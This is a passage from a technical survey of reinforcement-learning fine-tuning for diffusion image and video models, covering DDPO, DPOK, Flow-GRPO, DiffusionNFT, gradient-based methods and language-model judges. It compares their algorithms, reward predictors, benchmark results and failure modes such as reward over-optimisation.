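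DDPO also rescales each raw score by subtracting the running mean of the scores for that prompt and dividing by their running standard deviation. Suppose pictures of wolves have averaged 5.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A picture that scores 6.2 then counts as +1.5, and one that scores 5.7 counts as −1. Without this step, if all the pictures for a prompt scored highly, training would push the policy towards every one of them, good or bad, and the differences between their scores would be a small part of the signal.

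*PRDP* (2024), a paper on a later training method, reports that this per-prompt normalisation is key to DDPO's stability, and that DDPO fails with about 100,000 prompts. This may be because each prompt then comes up too rarely to give a decent average. In a run of 50,000 pictures with 398 prompts, each prompt comes up about 126 times, but with 100,000 prompts, most would come up once or never.

Training also had to account for guidance, which Stable Diffusion relies on for good pictures. The network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference. With the guidance weight of 5 that Black and colleagues used, the result is five times the first prediction minus four times the second. When they trained only the prediction with the prompt, the pictures deteriorated quickly after the first round, probably because the weight no longer suited the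 changed network. They solved the problem by training the combined prediction instead.

### Why reward-weighted regression did worse

Reward-weighted regression (RWR) was an existing, simpler way to use a scorer. The generator produces a batch of pictures, then trains on them with its ordinary denoising loss, giving more weight to pictures with higher scores. The usual weight is proportional to exp(k × r), where r is the picture's score. Black and colleagues set k to 0.2, so a picture that scores one point higher counts 1.22 times as much. They also tried a cruder version that discards the worst 90% and weights the rest equally.

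RWR's target is sensible, because its exponential weight also appears in the ideal solution of the RLHF objective. Black (2023), in *Training diffusion models with reinforcement learning*, a blog post that shares the paper's title, attributes RWR's problems to "two levels of approximation". Weighted regression maximises the reward only approximately, even when the model's log-probabilities are available. A diffusion model's log-probabilities are not available, so RWR uses the denoising loss instead, which is derived from a bound on the log-probability of the finished picture. DDPO avoids both approximations because it follows the gradient of the expected reward and uses the exact probability of every denoising step.

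For the same number of scored pictures, both versions of DDPO reached higher values of all three rewards compared than both versions of RWR did. Importance sampling did slightly better than the plain score-function estimate, probably because it makes extra updates. The two RWR weightings performed about equally.

But DDPO had another advantage that could have explained the result. It collected new pictures every 256 samples, while RWR collected 10,000 at a time and so spent much longer training on stale ones. Black and colleagues therefore varied how often RWR generated new pictures. Generating them more often helped up to a point and then made the results worse, and RWR didn't match DDPO at any setting. So fresh data explains at most some of the gap, and the exact probabilities are the most likely explanation for the rest.

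### Three kinds of scorer

File size is the simplest reward to explain. The program saves each picture as a JPEG and either penalizes its size in kilobytes, so that the policy learns to make pictures that compress well, or rewards it, so that the policy learns to make pictures that compress poorly. Captions on the web rarely mention file size, so no prompt can ask for it. Black and colleagues trained on the names of 398 animals for these tasks. Because file size doesn't involve anyone's preferences, the tasks test the algorithm on its own, without testing a preference predictor.

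The aesthetic-quality experiment used a predictor from LAION, a non-profit group that publishes open image datasets. The predictor is a linear model on top of CLIP, which turns a picture into a list of numbers; the predictor then computes a weighted sum of them. LAION had trained it on 176,000 human ratings of single pictures on a scale from 1 to 10, whereas ImageReward and PickScore were trained on pairwise choices. According to *DPOK*, LAION's predictor had already been used to filter low-quality pictures out of Stable Diffusion's training data. The training prompts for this task named 45 common animals.

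The last reward measured whether the picture matched its prompt, which combined one of the 45 animals with one of three activities: riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. LLaVA, an open vision-language model, received each picture with a question such as "what is happening in this image?" and wrote a short description. Black and colleagues then compared the description with the prompt using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. They used the recall version, which checks how much of the prompt turns up in the description. If the prompt includes riding a bike, the picture loses points when the description leaves out the bike, but not when it mentions a tree that wasn't in the prompt.

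LLaVA is a general-purpose model, so this reward is closer to the judge models than to the preference predictors. Black and colleagues presented the reward as a replacement for additional human labelling.

### What the training achieved

All the main experiments started from Stable Diffusion v1.4. With DDPO, 50,000 pictures, or about 195 rounds of 256, took about four hours on a v4-64 TPU pod, a cluster of Google's AI chips. The LLaVA reward also needed eight A100 GPUs to write the descriptions.

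The clearest result for the aesthetic reward comes from a small side experiment with the single prompt "wolf". The average score over 50 pictures rose from 5.95 before training to 6.63 after DDPO had scored 20,000 pictures. Black and colleagues compared this with universal guidance, which leaves the generator's weights unchanged and uses the predictor's gradients to steer each picture as it forms. Universal guidance reached 6.14. The standard errors were between 0.03 and 0.05, so both gains are real, and DDPO's is more than three times as large. Universal guidance took almost two minutes per picture on an A100, compared with four seconds for the trained model, but it needs no training run, so it might still take less computing time for a handful of pictures.

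This is good evidence that DDPO raises the predictor's score, but only indirect evidence that the pictures improved, because the same predictor was used to train the model and to measure the result. A developer who uses a ready-made predictor as the reward needs another way to check the result.

The pictures changed in ways that could not have been predicted from the scores alone. Under the aesthetic reward, realistic animals became artistic drawings. Under the LLaVA reward, the animals matched their prompts much better, but nearly all of them became cartoons. Black and colleagues suggest that pictures of animals washing dishes were probably mostly cartoons in Stable Diffusion's training data, so moving towards cartoons made the prompt easier to satisfy. Alternatively, they suggest, LLaVA may recognise the contents of a cartoon more easily. Their experiments do not distinguish between these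 explanations. In either case, the reward had no term for style, and DDPO has no KL penalty to preserve it.

Without that penalty, someone has to decide when to stop training. Long runs ended in noise under one reward and in misspelt number words that LLaVA wrongly rewarded under another, so Black and colleagues inspected the checkpoints and chose the last one before each model began to deteriorate. The procedure therefore still relied on people judging the policy's outputs, but to choose a stopping point rather than to provide training data.

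The effects of training carried over to prompts not used in training. The aesthetic score rose about as much for 38 new animals as for the 45 in training, and somewhat less for 50 everyday objects such as toasters and chairs. The model trained for prompt matching also improved on new activities, such as a duck taking an exam. On the project's web page, Black and colleagues add that this improvement carried over much less to objects, such as an apple playing soccer.

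Transfer between the training prompts also mattered. The original model never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike", and training on that prompt alone would probably never have helped, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy sometimes produces. The model learned to put dolphins on bikes by generalizing from prompts about other animals. A fairly narrow set of prompts can therefore be enough for a developer using a ready-made predictor, provided that the generator already succeeds at some of them occasionally.

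### A scorer that was wrong

In the original version of the aesthetic experiment, the policy learned to produce minimalist black-and-white line drawings. In July a GitHub user, seashell123 (2023), pointed out in *reproducing the aesthetic experiment* that Black's new version of the code produced no such drawings. The scores also differed, with the new run starting at 5.5, above the 5.1 at which the paper's curve ended.

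Black replied that the scorer had been faulty. The original experiments ran on TPUs, which by default multiply numbers in bfloat16, a format that keeps fewer digits. The lost precision changed CLIP's output far more than expected. For one test picture, the lower- and higher-precision versions of its features had a cosine similarity of only 0.8, where identical features would give 1. Black then tried the low-precision scorer on pictures from LAION's dataset and found that it gave the ugliest meme about the same score as the most beautiful painting. Black called the paper's aesthetic results "totally wrong" in seashell123's thread and promised to run them again, but admitted to preferring the line drawings.

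The "wolf" figures probably date from after the scorer was repaired, since a score of 5.95 for the untrained model would make no sense on the old scale. The current version of the paper still describes a shift to artistic drawings, so some of that shift seems to occur even with a working scorer. This is not very surprising, because the highest-rated pictures in LAION's data were mostly artworks.

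The scorer's fault doesn't undermine the comparison between DDPO and RWR, because the scorer still mapped pictures to numbers and DDPO was better at maximising them. But the episode shows a risk of using borrowed predictors. The reward rose as expected, the pictures looked attractive, and the fault came to light only when the code moved to different hardware. Scoring a few dozen pictures of known quality would have exposed it in minutes. A team that trains its own reward model can make the same mistake, but it normally tests the model on held-out judgements, a step that is easy to forget with a downloaded scorer.

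### DPOK: a borrowed reward model with a KL penalty

Like DDPO, *DPOK* treats denoising as a decision process, but it uses ImageReward as its scorer and adds a KL penalty. ImageReward was trained on rankings, so it is much closer to a reward model in the InstructGPT sense than LAION's predictor is. The DPOK team chose it over CLIP and BLIP because its scores matched human judgments better.

The KL penalty takes some extra work for a diffusion model. Ideally it would compare the finished pictures of the policy with those of the reference model, but that again requires the probability of a finished picture. *DPOK* proves that the divergence between the finished pictures can never exceed the sum of the divergences at the individual steps, and uses that sum as the penalty. Each term compares two bell curves of equal width, so it reduces to

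‖μ_θ(x_t, c, t) − μ_ref(x_t, c, t)‖² / (2σ_t²)

where μ_ref is the mean that the frozen reference model would have computed from the same noisy picture. The penalty thus adds up how far the two networks disagree along the way. To save computing, the team left out one part of its gradient, which accounts for how earlier steps change the noisy pictures that later steps start from, and found that training worked well anyway.

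Most of the experiments trained a separate model for each of four prompts: a green rabbit, a cat and a dog, four wolves in a park, and a dog on the moon. Reinforcement learning was compared with supervised training, which used 20,000 pictures from the original model, weighted them by the same ImageReward scores, and had its own KL penalty. Reinforcement learning also used 20,000 pictures, but generated them as the policy changed. It achieved higher ImageReward scores on all four prompts, and the supervised models often produced over-saturated pictures.

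Unlike the DDPO experiments, this one included human raters. Eight people compared sets of four pictures from the two kinds of model, 160 pictures from each in total, and on average preferred those from the models trained with reinforcement learning for both quality and match with the prompt. Both kinds of model learned from ImageReward, so the result favours online over offline training but provides little evidence about ImageReward itself. Neither group trained a reward model on Stable Diffusion's own outputs for these prompts and compared it with the ready-made one, so it remained unknown how much better a purpose-built model would have done.

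Another experiment shows the benefit of a ready-made predictor most clearly. Given the prompt "Four roses", Stable Diffusion tended to draw whiskey, because Four Roses is also a whiskey brand. ImageReward gave those pictures low scores. After training, the model drew flowers, and its average score rose from −0.52 to 1.12. Nobody had to collect comparisons of roses and whiskey bottles, because ImageReward had been trained on thousands of other prompts and already worked for this one.

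In a test on the green rabbit, the policy produced over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes when trained without the KL penalty. The policy trained with the penalty scored high on both ImageReward and LAION's aesthetic predictor, which was not used in training.

The team also trained on larger sets of prompts. For these, it added a value function, a network that estimates the expected reward and serves roughly the same purpose as DDPO's per-prompt mean. The scores are averages over 30 pictures per prompt.

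| Prompt set | ImageReward before | ImageReward after | Aesthetic score before | Aesthetic score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-CoCo (104 prompts) | 0.22 | 0.55 | 5.39 | 5.43 |
| DrawBench (183 prompts) | 0.13 | 0.58 | 5.31 | 5.35 |

These gains are much smaller than the one for "Four roses", a single prompt chosen because the model got it wrong. The aesthetic score hardly moved, but it didn't fall, which is some evidence that the policy wasn't raising its ImageReward score by making uglier pictures. The team notes that training on many prompts took longer and needed more tuning.

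Black and colleagues compared DDPO directly with DPOK. They switched to Stable Diffusion v1.5, ImageReward and DPOK's four prompts, but trained one model on all four and used no KL penalty. After 20,000 scored pictures, all of DDPO's scores were higher, on both ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. This is not quite a controlled experiment, because they took DPOK's numbers from its paper, which reports only that one point in training. Still, *PRDP* also describes DDPO as stable and better than DPOK on about 400 prompts.

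The comparison does not show that the penalty is unnecessary. DDPO was ahead when the comparison ended, but its aesthetic score for the four wolves had begun to drop by 25,000 pictures.

### Is it still RLHF?

Black and colleagues classify the aesthetic experiment as RLHF, not as an alternative to it, because LAION trained the predictor on human judgements. That seems right to the extent that human preferences still determine the reward. But then the second stage, reward-model training, had already been done by others. LAION trained the model used in DDPO, and Xu and colleagues trained the one used in *DPOK*. File size is the only reward in these experiments that doesn't depend on a trained model.

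Many developers first encountered the method through Hugging Face, which hosts models and publishes open-source training software. The company uses the term RLHF a little inconsistently. Its general introduction, *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, divides RLHF into pretraining, "gathering data and training a reward model", and reinforcement learning. When the company added DDPO to its training library TRL, it described DDPO in the release notes, *DDPO for diffusion models*, as the "first RLHF + diffusion models algorithm", although DDPO covers only the last of those steps.

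Hugging Face's *Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization*, the TRL documentation for the method, requires the developer to supply a generator, a reward function and a function that produces prompts. It makes no claim about stages and leaves the source of the reward function to the developer. The example script downloads a ready-made aesthetic predictor to use as the reward function. The default settings keep Black and colleagues' 50 steps and clipping distance but switch off per-prompt normalisation.

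So the software shows that a developer can run DDPO without training a reward model, but it doesn't show whether a downloaded function is a good choice. The DPOK team was already concerned about this in 2023. The team expected many others to train on open-source reward functions, as it had, and said it was critical to thoroughly document the biases and failure modes of publicly available reward models.

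## Fixed predictors in larger image and video models

The 2023 experiments trained Stable Diffusion on a few hundred prompts at most, and DDPO failed in a later test with about 100,000 prompts. A company that wants to improve a generator for all its users needs a method that handles whatever prompts they write. Since 2024, several groups have built such methods, mostly by keeping the ready-made predictors and changing the algorithm.

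### A million and a half prompts

In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024), Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, mostly at Pinterest, trained Stable Diffusion v2 on 1.5 million user prompts from DiffusionDB, using ImageReward to score the images. They used 128 GPUs.

DDPO's per-prompt averages were impractical with so many prompts, so Zhang and colleagues compared each score with the average of the whole batch. This is cruder, because a mediocre picture for an easy prompt can beat the batch average. They also kept training the generator on captioned web images with its original denoising loss, to keep it close to its starting point. Without this, the pictures became grainy and less realistic.

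They then trained the same generator with four competing methods. Reward-weighted regression performed worse than DDPO in 2023. RAFT repeatedly fine-tunes the generator on its own highest-scoring pictures. ReFL and DRaFT use the predictor's gradients. Every run used ImageReward as the training target, and the scores below are for held-out DiffusionDB prompts.

| Method | ImageReward (target) | Aesthetic score | Training time | Rank with human raters |
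|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v2, untrained | 0.170 | 5.783 | – | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.845 | 5.918 | 12.1 hours | 1 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 0.438 | 5.821 | 33.8 hours | 2 |
| DRaFT | 0.818 | 5.645 | 8.4 hours | 3 |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 5.845 | 6.9 hours | 4 |
| RAFT | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5.5 hours (diverged) | 5 |

The human ranking comes from 400 prompts, with five raters for each pair of pictures. Raters preferred the new method's pictures to the untrained model's 80.3% of the time, and to each rival's as well. ImageReward scores did not match the human ranking. ReFL had by far the highest score but came fourth with raters, because it had learned to fill its pictures with excessive detail and fine-grained noise. Reward-weighted regression scored about a third as high and came second.

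The conditions favoured ImageReward. Its training prompts and 300 of the 400 test prompts came from DiffusionDB, and Zhang and colleagues based their raters' instructions on those given to ImageReward's annotators. On PartiPrompts, a separate set of difficult prompts, the ImageReward score rose less, from 0.414 to 0.731. The aesthetic score isn't entirely independent either, since LAION's aesthetic predictor had selected the web images used in training.

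Optimising ImageReward also made the people in the pictures less varied in skin tone. Zhang and colleagues used a classifier to sort them into four skin tones and found that the distance from an even split grew from 0.567 to 0.659. They then trained one model on three rewards: ImageReward, an even split of skin tones, and an object detector's confidence that everything in the prompt was present. This model scored 0.701 on ImageReward, compared with 0.273 before training and 0.783 for the model trained on ImageReward alone, and the distance from an even split fell to 0.499. It achieved 84% of the ImageReward gain made by the model trained only on that reward, and the equivalent figures were 77% for skin tone and 66% for objects. One training run can therefore optimise several fixed scorers, though each score improves less than when it is the only reward.

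### Making a deterministic sampler random

Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX are flow models. During their original training, a program mixes a picture x with random noise ε,

x_t = (1 − t) × x + t × ε

and the network learns to predict the velocity v = ε − x, the direction from the picture to the noise. To generate a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise at t = 1 and takes small steps the other way, x_{t−Δt} = x_t − v × Δt, until t = 0. Mathematically, it solves an ordinary differential equation (ODE).

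This sampler adds no randomness after the initial noise. DDPO needs the probability of each step, but here each step has only one possible outcome. The policy also can't explore by trying different steps from the same noisy image.

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, both from May 2025, solve this by switching to a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which adds randomness at every step. Flow-GRPO's version is

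x_{t−Δt} = x_t − [v + (g² / 2t) × ε̂] × Δt + g × √Δt × z

Here ε̂ = x_t + (1 − t) × v is the network's implied estimate of the noise in the picture, z is fresh noise, and g sets the amount of randomness. The extra term in the brackets removes a little more of the old noise, and the last term adds new noise. For small enough steps these effects balance, so the random sampler produces the same range of pictures as the deterministic one. Each step is now a draw from a bell curve with a known centre and width, as in DDPO.

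Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *DanceGRPO* that too little randomness made training on FLUX much less effective, while a level above 0.3 sometimes left visible noise in the finished pictures.

### Comparing pictures within a group

Both methods take the rest of their algorithm from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1. For each prompt:

1. The policy generates a group of pictures with the random sampler.
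2. The fixed predictor scores each finished picture.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation, which gives each picture an advantage.
4. The update makes the steps behind pictures with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with PPO's clipping to keep each change small.

If four pictures score 0.30, 0.32, 0.34 and 0.36, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The program needs no history for the prompt, so it can use each prompt just once. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a generic version of the algorithm in which scoring is a single line that calls a reward function, so a developer can swap predictors without changing the rest of the code.

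Xue and colleagues, at ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong, trained on more than 10,000 prompts. They gave all the images in a group the same initial noise, because different noise led to unstable training and reward hacking in video. They left out the KL penalty after finding that it made little difference.

On Stable Diffusion v1.4, training against HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2, raised the HPSv2.1 score from 0.239 to 0.365, compared with 0.297 for DDPO with the same reward. Three scores that were not training targets also rose, including GenEval, the automatic test of objects, colours and positions, which went from 0.421 to 0.521.

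FLUX, a much stronger generator, reacted differently. Bold marks the scores used as training targets.

| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 | CLIP score | PickScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.224 | 0.659 |
| Trained on HPSv2.1 | **0.372** | 0.376 | 0.230 | 0.561 |
| Trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP | **0.343** | **0.427** | 0.228 | 0.687 |

Training with HPSv2.1 alone raised the policy's preference score, but its images followed the prompt less well and looked unnaturally oily. Adding CLIP, which measures how well image and text match, more than reversed the drop in GenEval, a test of prompt following. PickScore rose in both runs, so it would not have revealed the problem. It was trained on similar human choices, so it probably shares some of HPSv2.1's biases.

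Xue and colleagues combined the two rewards by computing each picture's advantage separately under each predictor and adding the advantages. Adding the raw scores would have given more weight to the predictor whose scores varied more.

### Video

For video, finding a usable predictor was harder than adapting the algorithm. Xue and colleagues tried three. VideoScore gave unstable scores, and VisionReward-Video, which rates 29 aspects of a video, was inaccurate on individual aspects. They settled on VideoAlign, which rates visual quality, motion and match with the prompt. But they dropped the prompt-match score because it was also unstable, so the reward for their text-to-video model didn't measure whether the video showed what the prompt described.

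On HunyuanVideo, a text-to-video model, the two scores used as training targets both rose, visual quality from 4.51 to 7.03 and motion quality from 1.37 to 3.85. Xue and colleagues report the motion gain as 181%, but a percentage is hard to interpret on a learned scale that may have no natural zero. They trained SkyReels-I2V, which animates a given picture, on motion quality alone because the starting picture largely determines the rest.

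Human artists compared outputs from before and after training, on 240 prompts for FLUX and 200 for each video model. They consistently preferred the trained versions, which supports the claim that fixed predictors can improve large models.

### LOOP's leave-one-out baseline

*A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) introduces LOOP (leave-one-out PPO), a close relative of GRPO. Like GRPO, LOOP generates several pictures per prompt, but it compares each picture's score with the average of the others. If four pictures score 5, 6, 6 and 7, the best one gets 7 − 5.67 = 1.33. Subtracting the mean of all four would give only 1, because that mean includes the picture's own high score.

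LOOP doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores. With that division, a group whose scores differ by a thousandth produces advantages as large as those from a group whose scores differ by a tenth, so random differences between nearly identical pictures can drive the update.

Gupta and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v2 on the automatic scorers of T2I-CompBench, a benchmark that checks whether objects have the colours, shapes and textures given in the prompt. All the scores below come from the same scorers used in training, measured on held-out prompts.

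| Training | Colour | Shape | Texture | Spatial relations | Number of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.507 | 0.422 | 0.492 | 0.134 | 0.458 |
| DDPO | 0.682 | 0.566 | 0.691 | 0.196 | 0.510 |
| LOOP, 4 pictures per prompt | 0.786 | 0.668 | 0.752 | 0.214 | 0.542 |

In a separate run on aesthetic quality, LOOP reached 7.71 and DDPO 6.68. Both methods used the same number of prompts, but LOOP generated and scored four pictures per prompt and DDPO only one. With two pictures per prompt, LOOP did about as well as DDPO. Much of the gain may therefore come from the additional pictures. The gain is still useful to a developer with few prompts and a scorer that needs little compute, but less so when scoring needs a lot.

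### Training on the noising process: DiffusionNFT

The methods so far treat generation as a series of decisions, so they need a random sampler and have to record the steps. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids both by training on the forward process, which adds noise to a finished picture and was also used in the generator's original training.

The policy generates a group of pictures with any sampler, and a fixed scorer rates them. The program turns each score into a number r between 0 and 1:

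r = 0.5 + 0.5 × clip((score − group mean) / Z, −1, 1)

where Z sets the scale and clip cuts off values outside the range. An average picture gets 0.5. The program then adds fresh noise to the finished picture, which gives a noisy version and the true velocity v, and minimises

r × ‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r) × ‖v⁻ − v‖²

with v⁺ = (1 − β) × v_old + β × v_θ and v⁻ = (1 + β) × v_old − β × v_θ. Here v_θ is the prediction of the network in training, v_old that of the network that generated the pictures, and β controls the strength of the update.

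The formula is easier to read with β = 1, one of the settings Zheng and colleagues used. For a single noisy picture, the loss is then smallest at

v_θ = v_old + (2r − 1) × (v − v_old)

If r = 1, the network learns to reproduce the picture, as in ordinary training. If r = 0.5, it should stay where it is. If r = 0, it should move the same distance in the opposite direction. Without the bad pictures' part of the loss, the rewards collapsed almost at once.

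Zheng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on five rewards together: GenEval, the accuracy of text in the image, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore. The first two are rules that rely on a fixed detector or text reader, and the other three are learned scorers. The team compared the resulting model with Flow-GRPO's published models, each trained on one reward. Bold again marks training targets.

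| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | Written text | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | Aesthetic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with guidance | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.279 | 5.36 | 0.85 |
| Flow-GRPO on GenEval | **0.95** | 0.66 | 22.51 | 0.274 | 5.32 | 1.06 |
| Flow-GRPO on written text | 0.66 | **0.92** | 22.41 | 0.280 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| Flow-GRPO on PickScore | 0.54 | 0.68 | **23.50** | 0.316 | 5.90 | 1.29 |
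| DiffusionNFT on five rewards | **0.94** | **0.91** | **23.80** | **0.331** | 6.01 | 1.49 |

Training on PickScore alone lowered the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.54, and training on HPSv2.1 alone also lowered it for FLUX. The two cases involved different base models, predictors and training teams, so this looks like a general weakness of using one preference predictor on a generator that already follows prompts fairly well. Including GenEval in the reward prevents the drop, but GenEval is then no longer an independent test.

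In direct comparisons on single rewards, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO. Zheng and colleagues also report that GenEval rose from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 steps, but the 0.24 is the starting score without guidance, a setting people don't normally use. With guidance, the starting score is 0.63. The evidence for better pictures consists of automatic scores, and even the held-out scores come from predictors of human taste that may share the biases of PickScore and HPSv2.1.

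### Gradients through the predictor: ReFL and DRaFT

Reinforcement learning uses one number per picture from the scorer. If the scorer is a neural network, a developer can also compute its gradient, which shows how to change every pixel to raise the score. For a 512-by-512-pixel picture with three colour channels, the gradient contains 786,432 numbers. The developer can then use the chain rule to work out how to change the generator's weights.

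Backpropagating the reward through every denoising step takes a lot of memory, and the gradients can become unstable. ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced together with ImageReward, stops at a randomly chosen late step, predicts the finished image in a single step, and scores that prediction. It then backpropagates through only that step. DRaFT generates the whole image but can restrict the backward pass to the last few steps. Its DRaFT-LV variant backpropagates through only the final step and averages over several freshly noised copies of the image.

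The gain in speed is moderate. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, ReFL took 6.9 hours and DRaFT 8.4, against 12.1 for reinforcement learning on the same GPUs, even though DRaFT needed about four times as many updates as reinforcement learning. ReFL also reached a much higher score, but the human raters didn't like the result. Zhang and colleagues suspect that direct access to the gradient makes the predictor's mistakes easier to exploit, but their experiment doesn't establish this, because ReFL also pushed the score much further than the other methods did. ReFL's advantage in final score isn't universal, since it reached 0.357 on HPSv2.1 and DanceGRPO reached 0.365 in Xue and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion v1.4.

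The larger drawback is that relying on gradients limits the choice of reward. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2.1 provide gradients, but an object count, a spelling check or a scorer on someone else's server doesn't. The file-size reward from the DDPO experiments doesn't either, so researchers who use gradients instead minimise the difference between a picture and its compressed copy, which changes smoothly with the pixels. Xue and colleagues add that, for video, passing gradients through the reward model uses too much GPU memory.

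### Reward fine-tuning in 2026

*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, a March 2026 survey, reports that research around Flow-GRPO has grown rapidly since mid-2025 and now covers video, speech, 3D objects and robot control. It also describes visual models as more susceptible to reward hacking than language models.

Some of the new work saves computing by training on fewer denoising steps. *Do Less, Achieve More* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents AdaScope, an addition to existing methods that applies reinforcement learning only to the middle of the process. Training starts once the predicted picture's match with the prompt has settled and stops once the reward has levelled off. Yan and colleagues argue that the model learns little from early steps because they are too far from the final score, and that training on late steps encourages reward hacking. They report a 66% improvement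 in performance. They also report a reduction in computing, by 59% according to the abstract but to 59% of the original amount according to the introduction.

Xue and colleagues' results partly conflict with this finding. In their tests on an image version of HunyuanVideo, the first 30% of steps contributed most to learning, although training on those steps alone did worse than training on all of them. The two groups used different methods and may both be right about their own models, so a developer can't assume that the early steps are unnecessary.

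Passaro, Ruscio and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning*, return to gradients. Their method, SERF, appeared in November and works as follows:

1. The current policy generates a finished picture x with an ordinary deterministic sampler, in as few as five steps.
2. The program computes the predictor's gradient ∇R(x) at that picture, once.
3. It adds fresh noise to x at several randomly chosen levels.
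4. For each noisy version, the network learns to predict the frozen reference model's velocity plus ∇R(x).

Passaro and colleagues define the velocity as pointing from the noise to the picture, so adding the gradient steers generation towards a higher score. The reference velocity limits how far the policy can drift, much as a KL penalty does. In the last step, SERF takes a shortcut by assuming that a small change to the noisy picture carries over directly to the finished one, whereas an exact method would calculate the effect. The shortcut is inaccurate, but Passaro and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions the resulting direction still raises the expected reward.

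They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore in one set of runs and on HPSv2.1 in another. Each run took about three GPU-hours. In the PickScore runs, PickScore rose from 21.54 to 23.45 on held-out Pick-a-Pic prompts. Two scores that weren't training targets also rose, HPSv2.1 from 0.293 to 0.324 and ImageReward from 0.97 to 1.21. In the HPSv2.1 runs, HPSv2.1 rose from 0.294 to 0.364, PickScore from 22.36 to 23.12 and ImageReward from 1.01 to 1.32.

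At about the same PickScore, DRaFT-LV reached only 1.04 on ImageReward. Its pictures for any one prompt were also more alike, with a diversity of 0.063 versus 0.095 for SERF and 0.128 for the untrained model. So two methods that use gradients from the same fixed predictor can have quite different side effects. SERF also had the lowest FID, a common measure of image quality, but Passaro and colleagues computed it against the untrained model's pictures, so here it mainly measures how far each policy moved from its starting point.

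These comparisons used score levels chosen to avoid pronounced reward hacking. As with DDPO in 2023, someone still has to decide how far to optimize the model against the predictor.

The choice of rewards has changed less than the algorithms. SERF's two main targets date from 2023. *DanceGRPO Trainer*, a training recipe in the open-source library verl-omni, uses the newer HPSv3 to train Wan2.2, a video model with 5 billion parameters. HPSv3 was trained on still pictures, so on its own it has no obvious way to reward good motion. Researchers who combine rewards usually add a measure of prompt-following to a predictor of human preference, as Xue and colleagues did with CLIP and Zheng and colleagues did with GenEval.

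Human evaluation has become less common in this line of work. Zhang and colleagues had human raters rank five methods, and Xue and colleagues had them compare each model with its untrained version. The main results for DiffusionNFT and SERF are all automatic scores. The 2026 HPSv3++ study did use human evaluation, and it is also one of the few to vary the predictor while keeping the algorithm the same.

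## The case for a general-purpose model as the judge

The argument for using a general-purpose model as the judge is that it can already predict fairly well what people prefer, so a good prompt can replace both the preference comparisons and the reward model trained on them. It can also take new criteria as written instructions, whereas PickScore and the HPS scorers each reflect one set of past choices. The LLaVA reward in the DDPO experiments was an early attempt to use such a judge for images, but most of the evidence comes from language models.

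### Direct RLAIF

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model replaces human labellers in choosing between pairs of outputs, and the developer trains a reward model on those choices as usual. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested this at Google, along with a version called direct RLAIF that has no reward model. In direct RLAIF, the language model rates each new output from 1 to 10 while the policy trains, and the rating is used as the reward.

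The program doesn't simply read off the judge's rating. It looks up the probability P(i) that the judge gives to each rating i, rescales these probabilities so that they add up to 1, and computes the average

s = the sum over i from 1 to 10 of i × P(i)

which it then maps onto a range from −1 to 1. Suppose the judge gives the ratings 6, 7, 8 and 9 probabilities of 0.08, 0.24, 0.40 and 0.08, and spends the remaining 0.20 on words that aren't ratings. Dividing by 0.80 gives 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, so the average is 7.6. With a linear mapping, the reward is 2 × (7.6 − 1) / 9 − 1, or about 0.47. If another output gets 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for the ratings 7, 8 and 9, its average is 8.1 and its reward 0.58. The likeliest rating is 8 in both cases, so the average picks up a difference that a single number would hide.

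Lee and colleagues trained PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model, to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful conversations. Human raters then compared the results. The percentages show how often the raters preferred the policy named first.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Direct RLAIF (small judge) against the supervised baseline | 74% | 66% |
| RLAIF with a reward model (small judge) against the baseline | 68% | – |
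| RLAIF with a reward model (large judge) against the baseline | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF against the baseline | 73% | 64% |
| Direct RLAIF against RLAIF with a reward model (both small judge) | 60% | – |

The last row best tests whether to train a reward model on the judge's choices, because the two policies differed only in their reward. Direct RLAIF also did about as well against the baseline as RLHF did.

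In the dialogue task, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, so the improvement did not come from a stronger model. The PaLM 2 judges had been trained to follow instructions but not with reinforcement learning, which makes it less likely that a judge works only because it has already gone through RLHF.

Lee and colleagues explain the advantage partly by staleness. A reward model trained on the initial policy's outputs becomes less reliable as the policy changes, unless the developer keeps retraining it as Anthropic did. The judge isn't trained on those outputs, so it can't go stale in this way. They also suggest that a reward model trained on the judge's choices loses some of the judge's knowledge. The experiment doesn't show how much each effect contributes. It also doesn't rule out that the judge could be less accurate on unfamiliar outputs, because its weights are as fixed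 as a downloaded predictor's.

### Judges that reason before scoring

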